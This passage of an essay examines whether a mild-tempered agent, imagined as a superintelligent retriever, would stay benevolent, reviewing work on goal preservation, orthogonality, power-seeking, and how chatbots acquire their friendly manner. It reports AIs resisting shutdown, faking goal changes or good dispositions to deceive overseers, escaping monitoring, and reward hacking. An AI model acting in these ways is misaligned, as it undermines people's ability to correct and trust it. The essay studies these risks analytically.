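The dispute about the third step therefore depends on whether the dog's gentleness is a final goal. If it consists of the low fear and slow temper that Belyaev selected for in his foxes, goal preservation gives no reason to expect it to last. But if the dog wants people to fare well for their own sake, its intelligence will help protect that wish. Observers who have seen only that the dog is placid can't tell which kind of gentleness it has.

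A real dog may not fit either description. It wants to eat, to chase squirrels, to be near its owner and to avoid being scolded, and it has never had to decide which of these it wants for its own sake. Goal preservation takes effect only once an agent has fairly settled goals and can reason about them. Before that, as the dog began to make long-term plans, some of its wants would presumably become more important than others, and nothing in the argument guarantees that affection would be one of them.

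### When an agent would change its own goals

Even an agent with settled goals may sometimes have a reason to change them. Bostrom lists four kinds of case:

- An agent may need to win trust, so it makes keeping its promises a final goal and lets others check that it has done so.
- Others may care what its goals are, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
- It may already want to become a different sort of agent, such as a more compassionate one.
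- Part of its goal may take up a lot of memory and hardly ever affect a decision, so it deletes that part.

The last case could be bad for anyone the agent never expects to meet, though a superintelligence would probably have enough memory.

Miller and colleagues concentrate on dealings with other agents. They think an agent will usually change its final goal only if it expects the change to further its current goal, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of its goal. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing. An agent that makes itself visibly hate receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, because the other prefers $20 to nothing. But if both do this, they will never agree and neither will get anything.

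The same reasoning can make an agent kinder. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which is still too weak to stop its programmers from switching it off. The programmers could not trust a promise to look after them later, because the AI would have no reason to keep it once it became powerful. So the AI rewrites its goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and later extends its concern to all of humanity. Its new goal then keeps it from turning everyone into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so. Faking the change would have served its original goal even better, so the programmers would need evidence that is hard to forge.

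Bargaining can also destroy an agent's original goal. In another of their examples, an AI that wants paperclips allies itself with one that wants thumbtacks, and they seal the alliance by agreeing to value both products equally. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless the allies adopt its goals. The allies calculate that peace would produce enough extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of all the paperclips, so they agree. The first AI had good reasons for accepting each change, but it ends up hating paperclips. A retriever could similarly bargain away its family's welfare in stages. It could guard against this by refusing any change that would be a loss when judged by its original goal, but its allies might then trust it less.

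How much an agent changes its goals depends on its rivals. Miller and colleagues think that an agent far more powerful than all others would not need to bargain and would keep its goals. With a few serious rivals, it would probably make some changes. Among many equals all struggling to survive, it would give up nearly all its original goals to influence the others. A superintelligent retriever with no rivals would therefore have the best chance of keeping its affections. It would also be the hardest to correct if those affections turned out less kind than its owner had thought.

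### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that people who warn of dangerous AI use "intelligence" in two senses. The warning has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both but argue that the first requires general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, while the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If so, the premises can't be combined to support the warning, because they are about different kinds of intelligence.

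Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They also imagine a program for the board game Go that is clever enough to see that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. Such a program is already reasoning about things outside the game, and they see no reason why it could not go on to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

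Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but he doubts that it would often revise them. When the Go program asks whether something else matters more, it has to judge by what matters to it, which is winning at Go. It can understand the claim that killing everyone is bad and still reject it, just as people can with the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. On this view, its intelligence stops it from accepting a claim that is false by its own standard.

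The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine built to make paperclips could not come to see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make them until something worthier came along. This answer comes close to being true by definition, and Häggström admits that it is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of that kind, which is part of what he is trying to show.

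Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström thinks people do this because they are confused about what they ultimately want, so they try out one aim after another. Dung suggests that humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which nobody revises. Hunger strikers are a possible counterexample, though they may still want the food they refuse.

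The exchange shows that a mind that can question a goal won't necessarily change it. It leaves open how often a mind like ours would change its goals, and a retriever's mind is much more like ours than like a Go program. A dog that could reflect might wonder why it should care more about one family than about the people next door. It could decide to love everyone, or conclude that its devotion was an accident of upbringing and give it up.

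Häggström also describes a possibility between fixed goals and a single goal that all intelligent agents reach. An agent's goals might shift as it reflects, then settle at one of a limited number of end points, depending on where they began. If so, a gentle start could be valuable even if the gentleness itself changed. Nobody knows whether such end points exist, or whether a retriever would start near a good one.

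### Whether moral and general learning grow together

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that general intelligence and sensitivity to ethical concerns may have a common root. By sensitivity he means a reliable ability to notice what matters ethically and respond appropriately. If the two grow together, removing an intelligent system's ethical sensitivity would damage its ability to solve problems.

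He draws on research into how infants learn. By nine months they can tell from other people's behaviour what those people are trying to do, and by about sixteen months they can relate means to goals. People are the most important things in an infant's world, so to predict what will happen she has to learn how things look from their point of view. By the age of three or four, children will challenge an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or harmful.

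Railton also cites research finding that psychopaths, whom films tend to present as cold and brilliant, have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including bad outcomes for themselves. He concedes that people with "Machiavellian" personalities, who exploit others, can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time. But he thinks it takes more to build a community that shares knowledge than to take advantage of one. Self-driving cars, for example, would learn to drive safely much faster if they pooled their data than if each kept its own to gain an advantage.

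Dung replies that understanding morality is different from being moved by it. A superintelligence might write the best papers in ethics and still care only about paperclips. This answers the evidence about infants well, since a con artist also needs to see things from his victim's point of view. It is weaker against Railton's whole proposal, because the sensitivity Railton has in mind includes responding well.

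Dung says that a critic of the thesis must show that an agent needs particular final goals to acquire particular abilities. The research on psychopaths does not show this, because a developmental problem might damage both a child's conscience and his attention without either depending on the other, just as measles can damage both sight and hearing. The successful Machiavellians also suggest that goals and abilities are only loosely linked.

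Dung's own evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which engineers train an AI system by rewarding it for certain results. They can choose almost any reward, such as the score in a video game, and the system becomes good at getting it. Some systems have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of playing the game as its makers intended. Dung accepts that this may not hold for a superintelligence, because perhaps only some kinds of reward could produce its much broader abilities.

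He also considers an argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. The general pattern matters more than the exceptions, but it likely has another cause, since many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish relatives and did not need unusual moral insight to oppose Hitler.

Railton's proposal could still be right, and he doesn't claim that a superintelligence would have to be moral. It gives more hope for the retriever than for a machine that learned by maximizing a score, because the retriever would have learned about the world by living with people. But his answer to the Machiavellians depends on a community being valuable for finding things out, and a single superintelligence might not need one.

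### If there are moral facts

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Moral internalism, in its strong form, is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. Together, these views suggest an argument against the orthogonality thesis. If there are moral truths and we can know them, a superintelligence would know them. If internalism is also true, the superintelligence would want to act on them.

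Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The real figure is probably lower because, according to Dung, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists hold a weaker version, in which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or in which other desires can outweigh that motivation.

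Dung grants strong internalism for the sake of argument but still thinks the objection fails. He describes an amoralist, a person who can write excellent ethics papers and give good moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such people exist. They say that when an amoralist calls something wrong, he isn't making a genuine moral judgement, because he is only using the word as others do. If a superintelligence said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalism would likewise imply that it hadn't sincerely meant what it said, but wouldn't rule out the killing.

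A moral realist could answer that a machine without moral understanding would lack important knowledge, so it would not really be superintelligent. But that lack would not make it any worse at achieving its goals. If "superintelligence" is defined to include moral understanding, then a superintelligence may well be good, but engineers could still build an equally powerful machine without that understanding.

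Realism and internalism therefore give no guarantee. Häggström is sceptical of realism but thinks there is some chance that moral truth exists and would govern the conduct of any sufficiently intelligent agent. He points out that even this might not save us, because Bostrom has raised the possibility that pleasure is the only thing of value. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then replace human beings with matter that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

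If moral truth governed every superintelligence, a superintelligent crocodile would be as benevolent as a superintelligent retriever. The weaker kind of internalism, on which moral judgements move only creatures with normal feelings, is more favourable to the dog. On that view, a dog has a better chance of being moved than a machine with no emotions, because it shares many of ours.

### Working out what a goal means

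In Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, the argument starts from the vagueness of goals.

This philosopher points out that even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves a lot undecided, such as whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips made after all the paper and people are gone. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so an AI with a goal of any complexity would have to work out for itself what its goal was.

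It is hard to see how an agent could learn a final goal. If it corrects the goal by some deeper standard, that standard was its final goal all along, and if it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen answers that the agent can look for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and goals until they fit together and treating none of them as beyond question. He thinks people do something similar, as when Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money.

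Petersen next considers an agent's future selves, using the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's example, in which a woman called Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. To save a little on anaesthetic, she books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows she will refuse to go when the day comes, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. A coherent agent avoids such conflicts by making plans that its later selves will share.

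For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a later self and a descendant. Petersen argues that an AI would therefore see its descendants as continuing its project and itself as continuing the project of its makers, who presumably wanted usable paperclips. The makers' goals are in turn connected to other people's. Trying to fit all these goals together would be very close to ethical reasoning.

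Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and his argument doesn't cover an AI with a simple goal that its makers had specified exactly. The later steps of his argument are the weakest. An heir may know exactly what his grandfather wanted done with the money and, without contradicting himself, spend it on something else. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection to a similar view, that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent. Blurring the distinction between Caligula and his descendants would not make him kinder, because he could want them to suffer too.

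The argument is more useful as a way to examine vague goals. "Look after the family" is at least as vague as "make paperclips". A superintelligent dog would have to decide whether the family includes a distant cousin, and whether looking after a teenager means letting him take risks, which no ordinary dog has had to do. It might resolve the tension between loving its family and distrusting strangers by coming to care about strangers, or by getting rid of them. Goal preservation doesn't determine which, because the dog could claim to have kept its original goal either way.

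### Whether intelligence needs values

The most recent of these objections is Heylighen's. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that intelligence in the real world cannot work without values. His argument rests on the frame problem. An agent in a complicated world can't examine every consequence of every possible action, so it has to ignore nearly all of them. But it can't first examine them all to find out which ones to ignore.

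Chess shows the scale of the difficulty. With about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, a player would have to check 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences to cover every possible game, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world doesn't even have a fixed list of moves.

Animals cope because their values direct their attention. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it, and the animal looks for food and danger and largely ignores the rest. Heylighen concludes that knowledge and values evolved together and that the orthogonality thesis doesn't describe real intelligence. He says today's language models likewise absorbed human values along with human knowledge. He also argues that an agent that judged everything by a single goal, such as making paperclips, would face the same impossible search.

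Every intelligent agent needs some way to tell what is relevant, but this doesn't have to involve kindness. A burglar notices an open window because he wants to get in. A good route planner saves time by first trying roads that lead roughly towards the destination, so it tries different roads if the driver enters the bank instead of the hospital. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any person, learned to recognise promising positions with no aim except winning.

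Heylighen could answer that board games are closed worlds, and that nobody has shown that a single-minded agent could cope with an open one. This doubt is reasonable and close to the question Dung leaves open about rewards. But an agent doesn't need to be single-minded to be dangerous, since it could have hundreds of goals that kept its attention on what was relevant to them, and human welfare might not be one of them.

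Heylighen's account is more persuasive about animals, where it both helps and harms the case for the retriever. If a dog's intelligence grew up around its needs and attachments, its affection is not a separate part that a cleverer dog would leave behind. But for the same reason, nobody could raise its intelligence without changing its affection. To make a dog superintelligent, somebody would have to change what it finds important, because it would have to notice tax law, computer code and the early signs of an epidemic as well as footsteps, smells and its owner's mood.

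## How a mild agent could do harm once it is powerful

Suppose the retriever becomes superintelligent and loves its family as much as ever. The fourth step of the argument is that this love would still govern how the dog uses its new powers. An obvious reason to believe this is that a gentle animal has no wish to rule anyone, and greater intelligence would not seem to give it one.

### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

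Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador defended this view in their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They think people associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and leave offspring. But they argue that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. AI systems did not go through natural selection, they say, so they never needed to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

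LeCun and Zador suggest that if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, we might associate intelligence with cooperation rather than dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans do not seek dominance. But they also report that male elephants frequently fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. This is reasonable, since male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, but it also means that elephants are peaceful mainly if they are female.

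LeCun and Zador write that intelligence supplies "merely the means", separating it from goals much as the orthogonality thesis does. If so, intelligence gives an agent neither a wish to dominate nor a reluctance to do so. Their prediction that robots will stay under human command therefore depends on people managing to give machines the goals they intend.

*The selfish machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether AI escapes natural selection. It contrasts LeCun's claim with that of Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition in AI development is a kind of natural selection, which tends to favour selfish systems. Even if Hendrycks is wrong, a machine with no instinct for power could still seek it as a means to something else.

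### Power as a means to other things

Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence requires only an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. A superintelligent retriever that wanted only for its family to be safe for the next fifty years would be such an agent.

The dog can protect the family only while it exists, so it has a reason to stay alive even if it doesn't fear death. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats a well-known version of this point: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The dog also has a reason to preserve its present goal. Sharper thinking and more information would help it notice dangers sooner, and better technology would let it treat illnesses and build stronger defences. It would need money, materials and energy for all of this. Anyone who could switch it off or take away its resources would threaten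 the family's safety, so it would have a reason to put itself beyond their reach.

None of these steps requires anger or a love of power, and a machine that wanted to calculate the digits of pi would have reason to take nearly all of them. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such agents to drivers who have different destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the danger to come from indifference, not malice. A machine that cared about thousands of strange things would not hate people, but it might find that keeping them alive and free was not the best way to get any of those things.

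A superintelligent guard dog might keep taking resources even after its home was reasonably safe. Bostrom explains that a superintelligence that cared only about one small region, such as its home planet, could still use resources from elsewhere to strengthen the region's defences and to build computers that worked out how to look after it better. Once it could build spacecraft that copied themselves, a single successful launch would start a self-sustaining expansion, so even a tiny gain in safety might be worth pursuing. A devoted guard dog's home is such a region, so the dog's devotion would not by itself limit what it took from everyone else.

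### Whether agents pursue everything that would help them

Bostrom argues that because certain things would help many agents, many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026) objects to this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. More money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter to Thorstad. Even an agent that pursues some power may not pursue enough to disempower humanity. Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world, which most people find unappealing.

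This is a good defence of the retriever. If the dog cares about people, its care will count against any plan that hurts them, and the usefulness of power will not automatically outweigh it. But Thorstad's example works because an ordinary adult has several scruples that cover strangers as well as friends. The dog's defenders still have to show that the dog has similar scruples.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most agents would seek power. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They consider an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each, and they vary which state gets which reward. They prove that, for most ways of assigning the rewards, the agent does at least as well by going where it has more options, and being switched off leaves it with only one.

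As a simplified example, suppose a robot must settle in one of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If each state is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90 per cent chance that its favourite requires it to stay on. In reply, Thorstad replaces the "off" state with a place called Dreamland, which the robot can never leave and where it can do many harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states and there are nine outside it, the same reasoning gives a 91 per cent chance (90/99) that the robot will go to Dreamland and stay there.

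Either engineers can make robots safe by offering them enough sheep, or the number of states a robot can reach is weak evidence of what it will do. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second view, which undermines the argument about switching robots off. A real robot acts on the values it has, and shuffling those values at random does not show what they are.

Tarsney thinks the sceptics go too far, and offers a partial defence. In Tarsney's model, an agent can rank final outcomes in any way, and it chooses whatever gives it the best result on average. Power is useful for a wide range of goals in this model, but it is often impossible to say which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a student who chooses medicine over law gains the power to do some things and loses the power to do others, so nobody can predict the choice just by assuming that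 the student wants power.

Tarsney finds that predictions that an agent will seek power become more reliable when the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Someone who could bring about any outcome would have everything that medicine and law could offer, and much else, so almost any goal would favour seeking such power. This matters for the fourth step because a superintelligence might get that chance, which no gentle animal has ever had. But the result assumes that the agent consistently maximises a single measure of value, and a dog may never become that kind of agent. Tarsney also leaves open how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of AI.

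### Agents that would leave power alone

Some goals take few resources to satisfy, such as a dog's desire for one walk a day. But Bostrom warns that even a goal such as "make 32 paperclips" may not be as modest as it looks. After making the paperclips, the agent could use more resources to keep checking that there really were 32. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as checking had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do. A retriever would be safer in this respect because it would rather rest than keep checking.

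A goal that ends soon also reduces the risk. Bostrom's argument assumes an agent that wants something in the future, so a dog that cared only about this afternoon would have no reason to gather resources. But such a dog would also be useless as a guardian, and anyone who made it superintelligent would probably want it to plan further ahead.

Other agents want a lot but have little ambition. Many people could become richer or more powerful but don't make the effort. If a placid temperament includes this contentment, it could protect people even from an agent that did not care about them. But contentment restrains people partly because gaining power takes effort. Someone who wouldn't cross the road to buy a lottery ticket may still accept one as a gift. A superintelligence could gain a great deal with very little effort, and Bostrom expects additional resources to keep getting easier to acquire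 as technology improves. A lazy superintelligence might also build a tireless helper to do the work for it.

A goal that includes other people's freedom gives better protection, because seizing power would defeat it. A woman who wants her brother to run his own life can't achieve that by running it for him, however easy it would be. An agent that wanted people to govern themselves would have a reason to refuse power over them, and that reason would not weaken as power became easier to take. Unfortunately, a dog's good character is least informative on this point. Dogs follow people, guard them and sometimes herd them, but there is little sign that a dog values its owner's independence.

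### Fox and Shulman's three routes to benevolence

An agent that didn't start with the goal of treating people well might still come to do so as it became more intelligent. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways this could happen. The agent might find good behaviour useful, acquire a lasting disposition to behave well, or come to value people for themselves. They argue that each route is either insufficient or unlikely to work for a highly intelligent AI unless somebody deliberately designs for it. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) restate the reasoning in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*.

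Much of the decency in ordinary life comes from people finding it useful to be decent. A shopkeeper gives the right change because he wants his customers to return and doesn't want trouble with the police. Yampolskiy and Fox quote the economist Robin Hanson, who hopes that the same incentives would work with robots. Hanson argues that if robots get what they want mainly by trading, people needn't care much what robots want. Even when robots become vastly more capable than people, they might respect our property because they use the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

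Yampolskiy and Fox reply that a superintelligence could escape monitoring, resist punishment and do without anything people could offer it. A state keeps the peace because it is stronger than any citizen, but it could not control an agent stronger than itself. LessWrong's *Benevolence* (2012), a reference entry that Fox began, concludes that benevolence is useful to an AI only while people have roughly as much power as it does. The shopkeeper would lose his reasons if he no longer needed customers and the police could not punish him, and his conduct could then change without his becoming any greedier.

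Hanson's point about law is stronger if there are many superintelligences, since each might fear a general breakdown in respect for property. But they could agree to protect one another's property without protecting ours. European settlers in North America had elaborate property laws among themselves and still took a great deal of land from the people already living there.

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) makes a better case that people's usefulness could protect them. Thompson uses a simple economic model to argue that even a greedy superintelligence might not take everything. If people could flee from one superintelligence to a rival, competition would restrain both. If a single superintelligence ruled everyone, it would have a stake in everything people produced, so it would gain more by keeping them productive than by plundering them.

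This could make the worst outcome less likely, but it would not make the autocrat benevolent. An autocrat that keeps people for their work gains from doing so only while they produce more than the same land and energy could produce in another use. If machines could do all of that work with less land and energy, the autocrat's reason to keep people would weaken, as British owners' reason to keep working horses did.

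Lasting dispositions are more promising, because they can make an agent keep its word even when it would gain by breaking it. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that such a disposition can benefit the agent who has it. If two farmers' crops ripen a fortnight apart, the farmer with the later crop will help with the early harvest only if he expects help in return. A selfish neighbour would have nothing to gain by returning the help once his own crop was in, so a farmer with the early crop who is visibly disposed to keep promises gets help that a selfish one doesn't.

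An AI might be better at this than a farmer, since it could show others its source code. If people rewarded weak AIs for adopting dispositions that outsiders could check, and kept checking as the AIs grew, the AIs might still have those dispositions once they were strong enough to break their promises without risk to themselves. Yampolskiy and Fox doubt this, because an AI would gain even more by faking a good disposition. If its skill at deception grew faster than people's skill at checking, its apparent goodness would do more harm than good.

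An ordinary retriever probably can't fake its character for ten years, so its owner has better evidence than people who inspect a clever machine. But once the dog became intelligent enough to know what she was looking for, her observations would be much weaker evidence, and she might not be able to tell exactly when that happened.

The remaining possibility is that an agent starts out cooperating for its own benefit and comes to value others for their own sake. According to LessWrong, people sometimes change in this way, an idea the site traces to Immanuel Kant. For example, a man may visit an elderly aunt hoping to inherit from her, and find after a few years that he would visit her anyway. Fox and his co-authors think a powerful AI is unlikely to change like this, because it would have a reason to preserve its existing goals.

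This objection applies to an agent that starts with no concern for people. A retriever that already wants its family to do well does not need to go through the change. The important questions for such a dog are whose welfare it cares about and how much.

### A worked example with a river

An imaginary elephant values each unit of food at 1 and each unit of distress it sees at −5. Grazing yields 10 units of food and causes no distress, so it scores 10. Raiding a village yields 12 units of food but causes 1 unit of distress that the elephant sees, so it scores 12 − 5 = 7. The elephant therefore grazes every day for years, and the villagers call it gentle with good reason, because it gives up food to avoid upsetting them.

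Then the elephant becomes intelligent enough to divert a river. Diverting it would yield 1,000 units of food and cause 500 units of harm, mostly to farmers far downstream. The elephant would see only 2 of those units of harm. The right-hand columns show how it would score each choice if it counted only the distress it saw, and how it would score each if it counted all harm equally.

| Choice | Food | Distress it sees | All harm | Score counting what it sees | Score counting all harm |
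|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graze | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Raid the village | 12 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Divert the river | 1,000 | 2 | 500 | 990 | −1,500 |

The elephant diverts the river, although its temperament, its concern and the weight it gives that concern have not changed. If it had cared about all harm, it would have left the river alone, since any weight above 1.98 would then have made it prefer grazing (1,000 − (500 × 1.98) = 10).

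While the elephant could only graze or raid, its raids caused no harm out of its sight, so nobody could have told whether it disliked distress or only the sight of it. If it disliked only the sight, greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily change that. The elephant would know what happened downstream but might not be troubled enough to stop, just as people know about slaughterhouses and still eat bacon.

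How heavily the elephant weighs harm matters too. Its refusal to raid the village shows only that it weighs visible distress at more than 2, since the raid would have gained it 2 extra units of food. Suppose another elephant counts all harm, but at a weight of 3. It also grazes, because a raid scores only 9, and it would refuse 1,000 units of food from the river. But if diverting the river yielded 2,000 units, the score would be 2,000 − 1,500 = 500, and it would go ahead. An observer who had seen it refuse smaller gains would not know whether it would refuse this one.

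Real elephants don't make such calculations, and the example leaves out two things that could save the farmers. First, an elephant can eat only so much. If 12 units were all it could ever use, diverting the river would gain it just 2 units more than grazing, and even its dislike of the distress it saw would be enough to stop it. Second, an agent might refuse to do certain things however much it stood to gain. Many people treat killing this way, and Thorstad describes his scruples as ones that he might bend but wouldn't throw aside for a great gain. But a dog's ordinary life rarely shows whether its restraint is this firm or would give way to a large enough gain.

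Some people hope that even slight concern for us would be enough to protect us. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly* nice, a discussion post, recalls a dispute in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued, against Soares and Yudkowsky, that AI would plausibly be at least somewhat nice to people, as people are somewhat nice to animals. In the river example, an elephant that gave all harm a weight of 0.1 would leave the river alone if diverting it yielded less than 60 units of food. Slight concern can therefore protect people when sparing them means giving up little compared with the harm avoided. A superintelligence with vast resources might give up little by sparing us, but by Bostrom's argument it would have uses for almost any amount of resources, so it might not regard a whole planet as a small loss.

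### Harm done out of affection

An agent can also do harm while pursuing a kind goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Thorstad quotes, imagines asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given everyone alive tumours because that is the fastest way to test treatments. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence would understand instructions so crudely. When he put the case to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, it refused and answered that the purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering. This is evidence that a machine can recognise what is wrong with the plan, but a machine that recognised this and gave it no weight could still act as Russell describes.

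A more familiar case is the parent who is so afraid of accidents that her son never learns to swim. She cares a great deal about the right person, and giving that concern more weight might make her a worse parent. A dog that is anxious about a child in a tree can only bark, but a superintelligent dog could fell every tree in the district. A machine with the maternal instincts that Hinton proposes might be as overprotective of everyone's children. Families could find it hard to object, because fewer children would break their arms.

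In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing proposes giving an AI of roughly human ability the final goal of loving humanity, before it improves itself to superintelligence. As it became more intelligent, it would learn more about what love is and what a loving agent does. Prinzing thinks that love, properly understood, would avoid what Bostrom calls "perverse instantiation", in which an agent achieves the letter of a goal but betrays its spirit. For example, a machine told to maximise happiness might put electrodes in everyone's brains.

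Prinzing wants a superintelligence to have two of the kinds of love that psychologists distinguish. Companionate love, the kind between close friends or relatives, involves trust, honesty and respect. Compassionate love is selfless and responds especially to distress or need. Prinzing cites research in which people found it contradictory to say that someone loved another person but wasn't invested in that person's well-being for its own sake. Love in this sense therefore includes benevolence.

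Love also includes knowing when to hold back. A father who wants his daughter to flourish may have to let her struggle with something he could easily do for her. Prinzing argues that autonomy is an important part of human well-being, so a loving superintelligence would be very reluctant to impose its own idea of a good life. This argument answers the worry that a superintelligence would act like an overprotective parent, and it resembles the goal of preserving other people's freedom.

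Prinzing's account treats freedom as one part of well-being among others, and the superintelligence would decide how much it counted. In Prinzing's example, Abe loves Bea but will not give her the house by the sea that she wants if he thinks it would be bad for her. Bea can buy the house without him, but if Abe controlled all the houses, she could not have it unless he agreed. Prinzing also considers a religious zealot who forcibly converts people for their own good, and replies that the zealot has false beliefs about well-being, while a superintelligence would have better ones. This reply addresses the risk of mistakes, but many people would object to someone else running their lives even if that person never made any.

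Prinzing's superintelligence would love everyone equally, so it would not hurt one person to please another. If two people each demanded that it take their side, it would probably withdraw from both. Prinzing also believes that love rules out some actions altogether. For example, someone who killed a healthy man to save five others with his organs could not plausibly claim to have loved him. An elephant that loved the farmers in this way would not weigh harm to them against its need for food.

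Prinzing prefers this plan to two better-known ones. In the first, Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Prinzing objects that working this out for eight billion people would take enormous computing power, and that even their improved selves might agree on little beyond basic needs. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could make a good guess without doing the full calculation. He has also discussed the second plan, which is to tell the AI to find out what is morally right and do it, but Prinzing points out that people disagree about morality at every level. An AI learning about love would at least have real loving relationships to study, though some of them are overprotective.

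Prinzing assumes that engineers have already solved the problem of teaching a machine what a word like "love" means. That problem takes a different form for a retriever, which already has affections. But its affection appears to be mostly attachment to particular individuals, a kind of love that Prinzing deliberately leaves out. Before the dog could be trusted with power over other people, it would have to learn to love people it had never met, and to let the people it knows take risks such as climbing trees.

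## What the friendly manner of AI models shows about their goals

Prinzing's plan needs a machine that has learned what love is. Millions of people already talk to chatbots that sound as if they have, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These chatbots are patient with slow users, apologise for their mistakes and will console somebody whose cat has died. Whether this manner is evidence of benevolence depends on how the models acquired it and on what they do when being agreeable conflicts with another aim.

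### How a language model gets its manner

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict how a text continues, using a vast collection of books, articles, computer code and online conversations. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this teaches it to imitate characters. They quote a story that an unfinished version of Claude helped to write. In it, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each person wants and knows. After enough practice, it can write as a nurse, a swindler or a robot from a science-fiction film.

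In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model on conversations between a user and an "Assistant" so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful, accurate and thoughtful. Marks and colleagues think this mainly selects and refines one of the characters the model can already produce. Anthropic has published a description of the character it wants, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), and uses it in training. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* says the company trains Claude to respond warmly.

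Claude sounds warm because its makers wanted it to, so we can't tell from its warmth alone whether it wants users to do well. But their intent doesn't show that the warmth is false, since a nurse can learn her bedside manner on a course and still care about her patients.

Training a model to be friendly is similar in some ways to breeding tame animals. Belyaev started by breeding from foxes that were a little less afraid than the others, and developers likewise strengthen a character that the model could already produce. Breeders and developers both judge mainly by behaviour, so either may end up with an animal or a model that behaves as they wish but lacks the temperament or goals they wanted.

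But a model that plays the Assistant can still play a swindler, whereas a tame fox can't take on the character of the fierce foxes that Belyaev rejected. Belyaev's team also needed decades to change its foxes, while developers can change a model's character in an afternoon. Unlike the foxes, a model can learn what its testers are looking for, because its training text includes a great deal about how companies train and test AI.

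Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the model underlying the Assistant has aims of its own. On one view, it does, and it plays the Assistant to further them. On another, only the Assistant character has aims, so developers can make the model safe by giving that character good intentions. If the first view is right, the model could still be dangerous even if developers did this perfectly.

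### Bad conduct that spreads

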